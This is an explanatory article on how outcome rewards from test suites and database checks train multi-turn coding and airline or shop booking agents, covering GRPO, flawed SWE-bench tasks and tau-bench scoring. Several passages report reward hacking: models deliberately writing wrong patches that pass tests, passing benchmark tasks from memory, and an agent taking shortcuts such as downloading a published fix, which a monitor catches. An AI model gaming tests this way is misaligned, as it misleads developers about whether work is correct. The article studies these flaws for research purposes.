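# Verifiable outcome rewards for multi-turn coding and booking agents

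## How a reward for the outcome trains an agent over many turns

A verifiable outcome reward is a score that a program computes from the result of an attempt at a task. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning, where a language model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The approach drew wide attention with mathematics problems, where an attempt is one long answer and the program only has to check the result. In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) dates the next phase from 2024, when researchers began to train models that work through dozens of steps inside a piece of software.

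In a coding task, a language model might receive a report that a date function crashes on 29 February, along with a working copy of the repository. The model searches for the function, opens the file, reproduces the crash, edits a few lines, runs the code again and submits its fix. A program then runs tests on the repository as the model left it. In a booking task, an airline customer might want to fly on Thursday instead of Tuesday. The model looks up the booking, reads the fare rules, searches for seats, tells the customer what the change costs and rebooks if the customer agrees. A program then compares the airline's database with a copy showing the correct final state.

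In both cases the language model is an agent: it acts in steps by calling tools and, in the airline case, by writing to a user. A turn is one message or tool call by the agent and the response to it, and a trajectory is the full record of one attempt. The environment is the software the agent acts on, here a repository in a container (an isolated software setup) or a database behind booking tools. The final state is the environment's condition when the attempt ends. The verifier is a program that checks the evidence an attempt leaves and returns pass or fail. An outcome reward is that verdict expressed as a number, given once at the end of the attempt for the result rather than the steps.

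*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the coding task. Each action is a command that the agent writes, such as a shell command or an edit to a range of lines, and each observation is the text the command prints. The agent sees only this history, not the full state of the machine. A submit command ends the attempt. Every earlier step earns 0, and the attempt earns 1 if the final patch passes the test suite and 0 if it does not. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same scheme for an airline agent. A second language model with written instructions simulates the customer, and the attempt earns 1 if the final database matches the target.

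*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on single answers as the one-step version of training over many turns. The model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets a score, which ends the episode. When an episode has many turns, the environment changes along the way, and the agent has to act on partial knowledge of it.

### From pass or fail to a change in the model

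Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for updating a model from rewards of one or zero. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares the rewards from several attempts at the same task.

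Suppose the agent attempts the date bug eight times, each time from a fresh copy of the repository. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. Two end with the tests passing and six do not, which gives the rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

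- passing attempt: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- failing attempt: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The result is the attempt's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the other attempts at the same task. The eight advantages add up to zero, since two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58.

The algorithm then goes through the attempt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token the agent wrote, it computes the small change to the model's weights that would have made that token more likely at that point, and scales the change by the advantage. The token becomes more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* also limits how far one update can move the model, and penalizes drift from a reference copy. The trajectory also contains tool results, but these come from the environment, so *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues,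 2026), a training method for search agents, leaves them out of the update.

The size of the push depends on how rare the result was within the group:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none passed | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
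| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none failed |

A lone success among seven failures therefore gets a strong push, and so does a lone failure among seven successes.

Some developers compute the advantage differently. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, skips the division by the standard deviation, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). In the example, the advantages would then be +0.75 and −0.25. Cursor is concerned about groups in which every attempt is equally correct and only a small extra term in the reward differs. If all eight attempts passed but one lost 0.01 for being long-winded, dividing by the tiny standard deviation would give that attempt an advantage of −2.65, the same as a lone failure gets in the table.

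Length raises a similar problem. *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each answer, so a token in a long answer gets less weight than a token in a short one. Cursor removed that averaging because it biases the model's output length. Golubev and colleagues average over all tokens in the batch, which gives long trajectories more influence.

### When every attempt gets the same score

In the top and bottom rows of the table, all eight attempts fail or all eight pass. The mean is then 0 or 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. The updates are multiplied by the advantage, so the agent learns nothing from these attempts. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual training curves do not reveal the problem, because loss and accuracy look stable even though the updates have stopped changing the weights.

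In *ModHarness-RL* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters won none of its training games in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played in text, so every group had zero advantage and reinforcement learning could not begin. *TRCA* (2026) points out that one failed attempt may have come much closer to success than another, but their final outcomes cannot rank them. Tests likewise cannot rank coding attempts that all pass. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) give this as a reason to score attempts with a trained model, which can prefer one passing attempt to another.

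More attempts per task make at least one success more likely. If an agent solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight independent attempts will contain no success about 85% of the time, and a group of 64 about 27% of the time. This fits what Barber and Denain heard when they interviewed 18 people in the industry about training environments, in a collaboration with Epoch AI, a research organization. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time.

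A task that no agent has solved may also be broken. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba found that unclear instructions and mismatched tests were much more common in coding tasks with no successes than in those with frequent successes. Golubev and colleagues dropped groups with zero advantage and, in the later stage of training, removed tasks that the agent had never solved. Before reinforcement learning, they ran the model ten times on each task, kept 6,548 passing trajectories and trained the model to imitate them, which raised its score on a standard benchmark from about 11% to 20%.

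Another solution is to reward partial success. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds 0.2 if all of them pass. The share of tasks with useful variation between attempts rose from 49% to 86%. This approach requires each test to check something the user asked for, so *SETA* removes tests that enforce unstated conventions. Partial success is harder to define for the airline customer, who gains little from a partly completed rebooking.

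### One score for every step

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In one of the two passing attempts at the date bug, the agent may have opened the right file at turn 4 and then spent turns 5 to 9 reading an unrelated module, but the tokens in all of those turns get +1.73. In a failing attempt, it may have found the right function quickly and then spoiled the fix with a typo, and both the search and the edit get −0.58. Working out which steps caused the result is called the credit assignment problem.

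The longer an attempt is, the harder it is to tell from the outcome which actions helped. Zhang puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one coding setup with an average of about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Tao and colleagues note that a successful attempt at a search task can contain redundant searches and pages opened by accident, which all get full credit.

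Training can still work, because misplaced credit partly cancels across attempts. If the detour through the unrelated module occurs in one of the two passing attempts and three of the six failing ones, its total credit is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or roughly zero. A step that occurs in both passing attempts and none of the failing ones gets +3.46. A step that occurs in all eight attempts gets a total of zero, however good or bad it is. The cancellation is only approximate, because the same command in a different context is a different prediction for the model, and because luck strongly affects the totals in small groups.

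Modecrua and colleagues measured something close to this in 5,952 attempts at airline tasks. Calls that exactly matched one of the target actions were 67 percentage points more frequent in passing attempts than in failing ones. For calls that only looked something up, the difference was 0.1 points. Agents need to look up the booking, but those that fail do it too, so the outcome provides little signal about lookups.

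Cursor relies on the same coarse credit to train its agent to summarize its own work, a skill that no test checks directly. When an attempt exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, the agent writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so over many attempts training tends to discourage summaries that omit vital details. Cursor reports fewer errors with this method than with a separate prompt for summarizing.

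### Other kinds of reward

A process reward is a reward or penalty for particular steps of the trajectory. *TRACE*, for instance, credits a tool call when its result makes the correct answer easier for a frozen copy of the model to predict. Process rewards can also hurt performance. Modecrua and colleagues gave their airline agent a small reward for every lookup, among other things, and it finished 14 points below a version trained on the outcome alone, although they attributed about 70% of that gap to a different learning rate.

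Rubric scores come from a language model judge that grades the work against written criteria. The Qwen Team uses them for web pages, where layout and visual quality matter and a pass/fail test reveals little about either. A judge can cover more of what people want than a test can, but the agent in training can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Users can rate the agent with explicit scores, or developers can extract ratings from users' replies and behavior. The Qwen Team considers users the most faithful judges because the intent is theirs. But a rating depends on what the user noticed and believed, whereas a comparison of two databases does not.

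### How widely developers use outcome rewards

According to the Qwen Team, the field generally considers a test suite's pass/fail result the most reliable reward for repairing code, and technical reports from several developers show it in use. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA trains coding agents on compilation results and unit tests, with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks per batch. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how to produce checkable coding tasks at large scale, each with an environment in which the code runs. OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning on real-world coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, to run tests repeatedly until they pass, among other things, but its description doesn't specify the reward.

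Barber and Denain call training environments central to how the leading laboratories train their models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. That sum would cover more than outcome rewards, because some environments use a language model as the grader.

Developers also seldom train released models on pass or fail alone. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in more than 150 simulated tool domains, with a reward that combines checks on the final database, checks on the tool calls, and a judge's view of whether the user got what they wanted. Such mixed rewards make it hard to trace a released model's habits to its outcome reward. Controlled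 training experiments are better evidence, but for booking agents they are recent. Modecrua and colleagues believed in 2026 that theirs were the first published results of reinforcement learning on tau-bench.

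## Rewards from passing tests in coding tasks

Most coding tasks with a test-based reward are made from work that programmers have already finished. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a user reports a bug in an issue. A programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge. Many pull requests also add tests for the new behavior. To turn one into a task, a developer restores the repository to its state before the merge, gives the agent the issue, and keeps the tests as the verifier.

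SWE-bench established this approach in 2023 with issues from 12 Python projects. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two sets of tests that come with each problem. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass on correctly fixed code. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and they check that it hasn't broken unrelated features. The agent sees neither set, and its fix has to pass every test in both.

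Suppose the date bug from the previous section is in a function that adds years to a date. Adding one year to 29 February 2024 makes it crash, because 2025 has no 29 February. The maintainers' fix returns 28 February 2025, and their new test checks for that date. This test fails on the old code and must pass after the agent's fix. An older test checks that adding one year to 15 March 2024 gives 15 March 2025. It must still pass, so the agent gets no reward if its fix for leap days breaks ordinary dates.

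### From a merged change to a training task

Researchers soon began using the recipe to train models as well as test them. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which SWE-bench uses. The Qwen Team now works at a much larger scale. *The Verification Horizon* summarizes its pipeline, which comes from *SWE-Universe* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They started with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, dropped very large changes and changes without tests, favored those linked to an issue, and kept about one million.

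A language model splits each merged change into a fix patch (the edits to the source code) and a test patch (the edits to the tests). A building agent then sets up a container with the repository as it was before the merge. It applies the test patch, installs the project's dependencies, and writes a short script that runs the tests. The reward comes from the script's exit code, where zero means pass and any other number means fail. If the project's tests are hard to run separately, the building agent can write a new test instead.

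The pipeline runs each script twice before accepting it. The script must fail with only the test patch applied and pass with the fix patch also applied. If either result is wrong, the building agent revises the script and tries again, up to a limit such as 100 turns. In a trial on separate pull requests, Chen and colleagues found that these retries raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

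A script can meet this requirement without running any of the project's code, by searching the source file for a line that the maintainers' fix adds. Such a script would reject a correct fix with different wording and accept a broken one that contained the line. The pipeline therefore has a language model read each script and reject those that only match text. On 320 sampled pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 built a script with the right two results 85% of the time. The rate fell to about 78% when text-matching scripts counted as failures.

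The result was 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. About 90,000 of them have no linked issue, so the pull request's title and description serve as the instruction. To test whether the scripts work as a reward, Chen and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained it on the rest with reinforcement learning. The model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42%.

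Each task also needs a working copy of its project with the right version of every dependency, which takes up space. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-MiniSandbox* that SWE-Gym's containers take up about 6 terabytes, or 2.5 gigabytes per task. The 50,000 tasks in SWE-smith, another training set, take up 295 gigabytes in total, because many of its artificial bugs were planted in the same projects and can share containers. Yuan and colleagues reduced this to 13.5 gigabytes by replacing the containers with isolated directories. They accept an environment only if the reference fix passes every test in it.

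These checks cover only the old code and the maintainers' fix. An agent in training produces a third version, and the checks provide little evidence of how the tests will score it. They also do not guarantee that the script includes tests that must keep passing, because a script that runs only the new leap-day test would fail before the fix and pass after it. *The Verification Horizon* acknowledges that these checks do not establish whether the tests match the instruction.

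### When tests judge a fix wrongly

A test suite gives a false positive when it passes a wrong fix. In the date example, an agent might change every 29 February to 28 February before adding the years. The new test passes, because 29 February 2024 plus one year comes out as 28 February 2025. But 29 February 2024 plus four years comes out as 28 February 2028, when the correct answer is 29 February because 2028 is a leap year. No test checks this case, so the agent receives a reward of 1.

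A false negative occurs when a correct fix fails the tests. For example, another agent's function might return 1 March 2025 for 29 February 2024 plus one year. This is reasonable, since some people with leap-day birthdays celebrate on 1 March and the user who reported the crash did not say which date the function should return. But the test passes only if the function returns 28 February, so this agent earns a reward of 0.

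The advantage formula from the previous section shows what each error does to training. Suppose only one of eight attempts is right. With perfect tests, that attempt would get an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38 each. If the tests also pass one wrong attempt, both passing attempts get +1.73, and training reinforces the wrong fix as strongly as the right one. If three of the eight attempts are right, each should get +1.29. But if the tests reject one of the three, that attempt gets −0.58, and training makes a correct fix less likely.

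If the hidden tests call a helper function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, most groups of attempts will fail completely and give the agent nothing to learn from. But if a single attempt in a group happens to use the right name, it gets the full +2.65. If enough tasks are like this, the agent has an incentive to guess the maintainers' choices, or to recall them if its training data included the project's later code.

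### How many tests are flawed

Much of the evidence on how often tests are wrong comes from benchmarks, which developers use to test finished models. It still matters for training, because training sets are built the same way and usually get less human review. For the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems to remove those with unclear instructions or unfair tests. OpenAI released the 500 that remained (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

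In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. It chose problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. In one, the user wanted a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. Any fix without a function of that name failed before any test could run.

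The tests for another 26 problems checked behavior that the instruction left out. For example, one pull request fixed three bugs in a function that computes modular roots. The benchmark's instruction describes only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so agents often fixed the bug described and still failed. The remaining seven problems had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model struggled with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 82 in 500, or 16.4%. The selection also makes false positives hard to find. Models tend to pass problems with loose tests, so a sample of failures would include few of them.

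OpenAI found signs that models pass some of the flawed problems from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the instruction does not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

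OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI (2025) had introduced it in *SWE-Bench Pro* as a harder benchmark with code that models had not yet seen. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

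In this audit, the engineers also identified loose tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Another 23% to 25% or so of the benchmark is broken in other ways, mostly through overly strict tests or missing or misleading instructions. That is close to the upper end of the 15% to 24% of tasks found unsolvable in a separate audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*.

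Agents can still pass many of the broken tasks. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may be loose, or the model may guess or remember what they require.

### Wrong fixes that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked directly for false positives in 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to three patches per task, aiming to pass the tests without solving the issue. It could see the issue, the tests that the fix must make pass, and the first 30 lines of the maintainers' fix, which it was supposed to avoid. Of the 127 patches that Rajan ran, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks.

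A passing patch could still be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the maintainers' version, first checking whether the code was identical. If it differed, a stronger model wrote a script that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. In three of the 14 tasks, the supposedly wrong patches were the correct fix, in one case with a trivial change. In the other 11, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the maintainers' fix, which gives a main rate of 22.4%. An earlier version of the audit skipped this comparison and reported 28.6%.

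The rate depends heavily on which model writes the patches and how much it can see:

| Model writing the patches | Tasks that accept a patch with different behavior | Tasks where the difference affects a case stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

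The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs. The last column is the stricter measure, because two correct fixes can behave differently in cases the issue doesn't specify. All of these rates come from models that were trying to write bad patches, so they show what the tests would allow. An agent trying to fix the bug may write such patches much less often.

SWE-smith's developers trained a coding agent to imitate 5,016 attempts whose final patches had passed the tests. To find out how often such patches are wrong, Rajan tested 873 of those that differed from the reference fix. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on a case described in the issue. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes, including one that removed a check requiring an encrypted connection. Most of the other differences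 were harmless, such as a change in the order of the output.

Other models reviewed the same 169 patches, and the rate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on how the models' verdicts are combined. No person checked them. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces.

How much harm such errors do is less clear. Rajan did not compare models trained with and without the wrong fixes. The paper cites one preregistered experiment that used GRPO on short programming problems, where scores on problems outside the training set differed by 0.20 points between training with and without leaky tests. Results could differ for long tasks in real repositories.

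### Repairing tests and filtering tasks

Developers can add tests to catch wrong fixes, but the new tests can also be faulty. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the bad patches, then ran them on the maintainers' reference fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the correct code failed 65. Adding them would have replaced false positives with false negatives. The simplest safeguard is to discard any new test that the reference fix fails.

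Repairing coding tasks by hand is slow. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. That is about 33 minutes per original task, and at that rate SWE-Universe's 807,693 tasks would take roughly 446,000 hours. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for wrong patches that would pass the tests in 100 of the second version's tasks, it still succeeded on 23.

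In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team filters its tasks automatically. A language model judge explores each task's container, reads the code and tests, and runs commands. It assesses whether the instruction is clear enough for an engineer to make a meaningful attempt and whether the tests match the instruction. It can also report that the tests are stricter than the instruction, which risks false negatives, or more lenient, which risks false positives.

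In some of the tasks that human annotators used to illustrate these problems, the instructions don't tell the agent what it needs to do to pass the tests. One instruction is just "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for an unrelated operator. Another refers to comments in a private Slack channel. A third describes a package that fails to import when an optional library is missing, but the tests check plasma physics calculations. An agent could pass them without fixing the import bug, and would earn no reward for fixing only that bug.

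The team compared the judge's answers with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's yes answers that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' yes answers that the judge also gave. The judge did best on the second question when it saw worked examples and the reference fix:

| Question | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction clear? | 100% | 83% |
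| Do the tests match the instruction? | 76% | 87% |

The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the code what the tests check. Among the human-labeled tasks that the judge approved on this question, annotators considered the tests a poor match in about a quarter. A filter like this therefore reduces the number of bad tasks but still leaves many. It also assesses tasks before training starts, so it cannot catch an agent that deliberately takes a shortcut, such as downloading the published fix. The Qwen Team uses a separate monitor to catch such shortcuts.

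The team trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model by reinforcement learning with and without the filter. *The Verification Horizon* reports better results with the filter on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. This is direct evidence that cleaner tasks can improve what an agent learns from a test-based reward, though it comes from training curves for a single model.

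All three benchmarks also use tests to decide whether a fix is correct, and OpenAI's audits found many flawed tests in Pro and Verified. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) train coding agents on similar tasks and caution that their results measure agreement with the tests rather than true correctness. Neither establishes whether maintainers would accept the code.

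## Rewards from final database states and completed bookings

A booking task has no merged code change to supply its tests, so someone has to specify the correct outcome. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set out a way to do this that later benchmarks have built on. It is the "tau-bench" on which Modecrua and colleagues trained their airline agent. Each task combines a database, a set of tools, a domain policy (the written business rules the agent must follow), a simulated user and a short answer key.

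### How τ-bench scores a conversation

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot open either database. It has to go through tools, some of which only read (look up an order) and some of which write (cancel a reservation). Each tool is a Python function, so the same call on the same data always has the same effect.

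The agent receives the domain policy in its instructions, and the tools enforce part of it. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself because the tools don't check them. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

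GPT-4 plays the customer from a written scenario that the agent never sees. It reads the agent's messages but not the tool calls, so it knows only what the agent tells it. When it writes a stop signal, the attempt ends and the verifier computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the target database, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Because the formula multiplies them, the agent earns the reward only if both factors are 1.

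In one scenario, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The return gives her back $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the return is the correct outcome. The answer key lists one database write, which returns the bottle and refunds her credit card, and the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

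The agent can look up any number of records and phrase its messages freely, since neither changes the database. It fails if it exchanges the chair, sends the refund to another payment method, or does not mention how much the exchange would have saved.

The check on messages is crude because it only searches for the characters of each amount. An agent that returned the bottle but swapped the two amounts in its closing message would pass, and one that rounded them to $54 and $42 would fail. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent can earn the reward after breaking a rule, such as by returning the bottle without Mei's explicit confirmation.

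GPT-4o's reward depends on the domain policy much more in the airline tasks than in the shop tasks. Deleting the policy from the agent's instructions lowered its success rate from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on shop tasks. Common sense is apparently enough for most of the shop tasks that GPT-4o can complete, so an agent training on them would gain little from reading the policy closely.

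### Why each scenario has one correct ending

The verifier compares the final database with a single target, so it would count any other acceptable final state as a failure. Suppose Mei's scenario didn't say how she wanted her refund. The simulated user might choose her credit card in one attempt and a gift card in the next. The agent could handle both conversations perfectly, but only one would match the target, so the reward would partly depend on which refund method the simulated user chose.

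The scenario therefore has to specify the customer's identity, wishes and preferences precisely enough that the domain policy allows only one outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each scenario, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo on it, read the conversation, and rewrote any instruction that had allowed a different outcome. They repeated this until they saw no ambiguity. They then ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes, since a task that agents always fail may have a faulty answer key.

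In a review of 115 GPT-4o attempts in the shop, 40 had failed. Four of those failures came from typos or ambiguities still in the scenarios, which the team then fixed. The other 36 were the agent's own errors. In a little over half of these, it gave a tool a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision under the rules, and in the rest it completed only part of the request.

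Because each task has a single correct final database state, the reward is objective and easy to compute. No person or language model has to judge the conversation, and any unwanted change to the database counts against the agent. But requiring a single correct state also limits which requests can become tasks. Real customers often leave choices open, as in "any morning flight next week." Several flights could satisfy that request, so a task writer has to add preferences until only one fits.

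### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that gets the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure this, defining it as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits settings where a program can pick out the working answer.

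If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates for that task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Say an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at the Mei Davis task. Of the 70 ways to pick four attempts, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two attempts failed, so every set of four contains a success and pass@4 is 1. Raising the measured success rate to the fourth power would give 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. That estimate of pass^4 is too high on average, because overestimating the success rate by chance raises its fourth power more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

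The average success rate can hide large differences in reliability. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others has an average and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent that solves each task half of the time has the same average, but its pass^8 is 0.4%.

Of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, GPT-4o did best, completing 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the original benchmark, reports that GPT-4.1 reached 74% on a checked version of the retail domain and 56% on a checked version of the airline domain.

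Newer models still have trouble with tasks of this kind. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, present Thinkingbox, a system for running such tasks, and a benchmark of 507 tasks built on it. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times:

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts (pass^20) |
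|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 has a pass^20 of 47.5%, so it solves nearly half of the tasks every time and its failures are concentrated in the others. If it had a 66.5% chance of solving each task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B is much less consistent. It solves 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 10.9% every time, so its results vary on about 78% of them.

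This variation is bad for customers but useful for training, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all get the same score. Li and colleagues used GRPO with Thinkingbox's verdict as the reward, and average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.7% to 13.3% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. These gains come from training on an outcome reward, whereas the scores in the table come from testing finished models.

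### When the customer can act too

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. At a phone company's support desk, though, part of the problem is often on the customer's own phone. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain to τ²-bench in which the simulated user also has tools. The agent can look up the customer's line and enable roaming on it, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The agent has to work out what is wrong and talk the customer through the fix.

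The verifier also computes the reward from assertions, short checks that a particular condition holds at the end, rather than by comparing the whole database with a target. For example, one assertion checks that the customer's phone has service. The developers build tasks from small pieces, each with an assertion, a setup that causes a fault, and a fix for that fault. If the setup turns on airplane mode, the fix is to turn it off. The developers combined pieces from 15 groups to generate 2,285 tasks and kept a balanced sample of 114. A program checks that each task stays unsolved until every fix is in place and that the assertions then hold. This is similar to the two runs that Chen and colleagues require of their test scripts for coding tasks.

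Agents did worse when they had to guide a user. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks in conversation with a user. When it had a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools, including the user's, its success rate was 18 percentage points higher. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points.

The simulated user can also make a correct attempt fail. Two annotators reviewed each conversation in a set and found that the user model made an error serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of shop conversations and 6% of telecom conversations. The agent gets a reward of 0 in such a conversation however well it performs. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the user's tools, which restrict what the user can do and make its reports depend on the phone's actual condition. GPT-4.1 played the customer in these conversations, and other models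 may make more or fewer errors.

### A purchase, the right purchase, and nothing else

A program can check a booking at three levels of strictness. It can check that some transaction went through, that it was the transaction the customer wanted, or that the agent made that transaction and changed nothing else. A fully correct booking passes all three checks, so their results differ only when the agent makes a mistake.

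WebShop illustrates the gap between any purchase and the right one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built an online store with 1.18 million real products and wrote a reward for the item the agent buys:

r = r_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

The factor r_type is low if the item is an obviously different kind of product. Suppose a customer wants a waterproof sneaker with soft soles, in black and blue, for less than $90. The request has two attributes, one option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. If the agent buys a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker for $80 but in red, it earns 3/4, even though the customer would probably send the shoes back.

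A simple rule-based agent types the customer's request into the search box and buys the first result without choosing a size or color. With partial credit, it earns an average reward of 45.6 out of 100, although it meets the full request less than 10% of the time.

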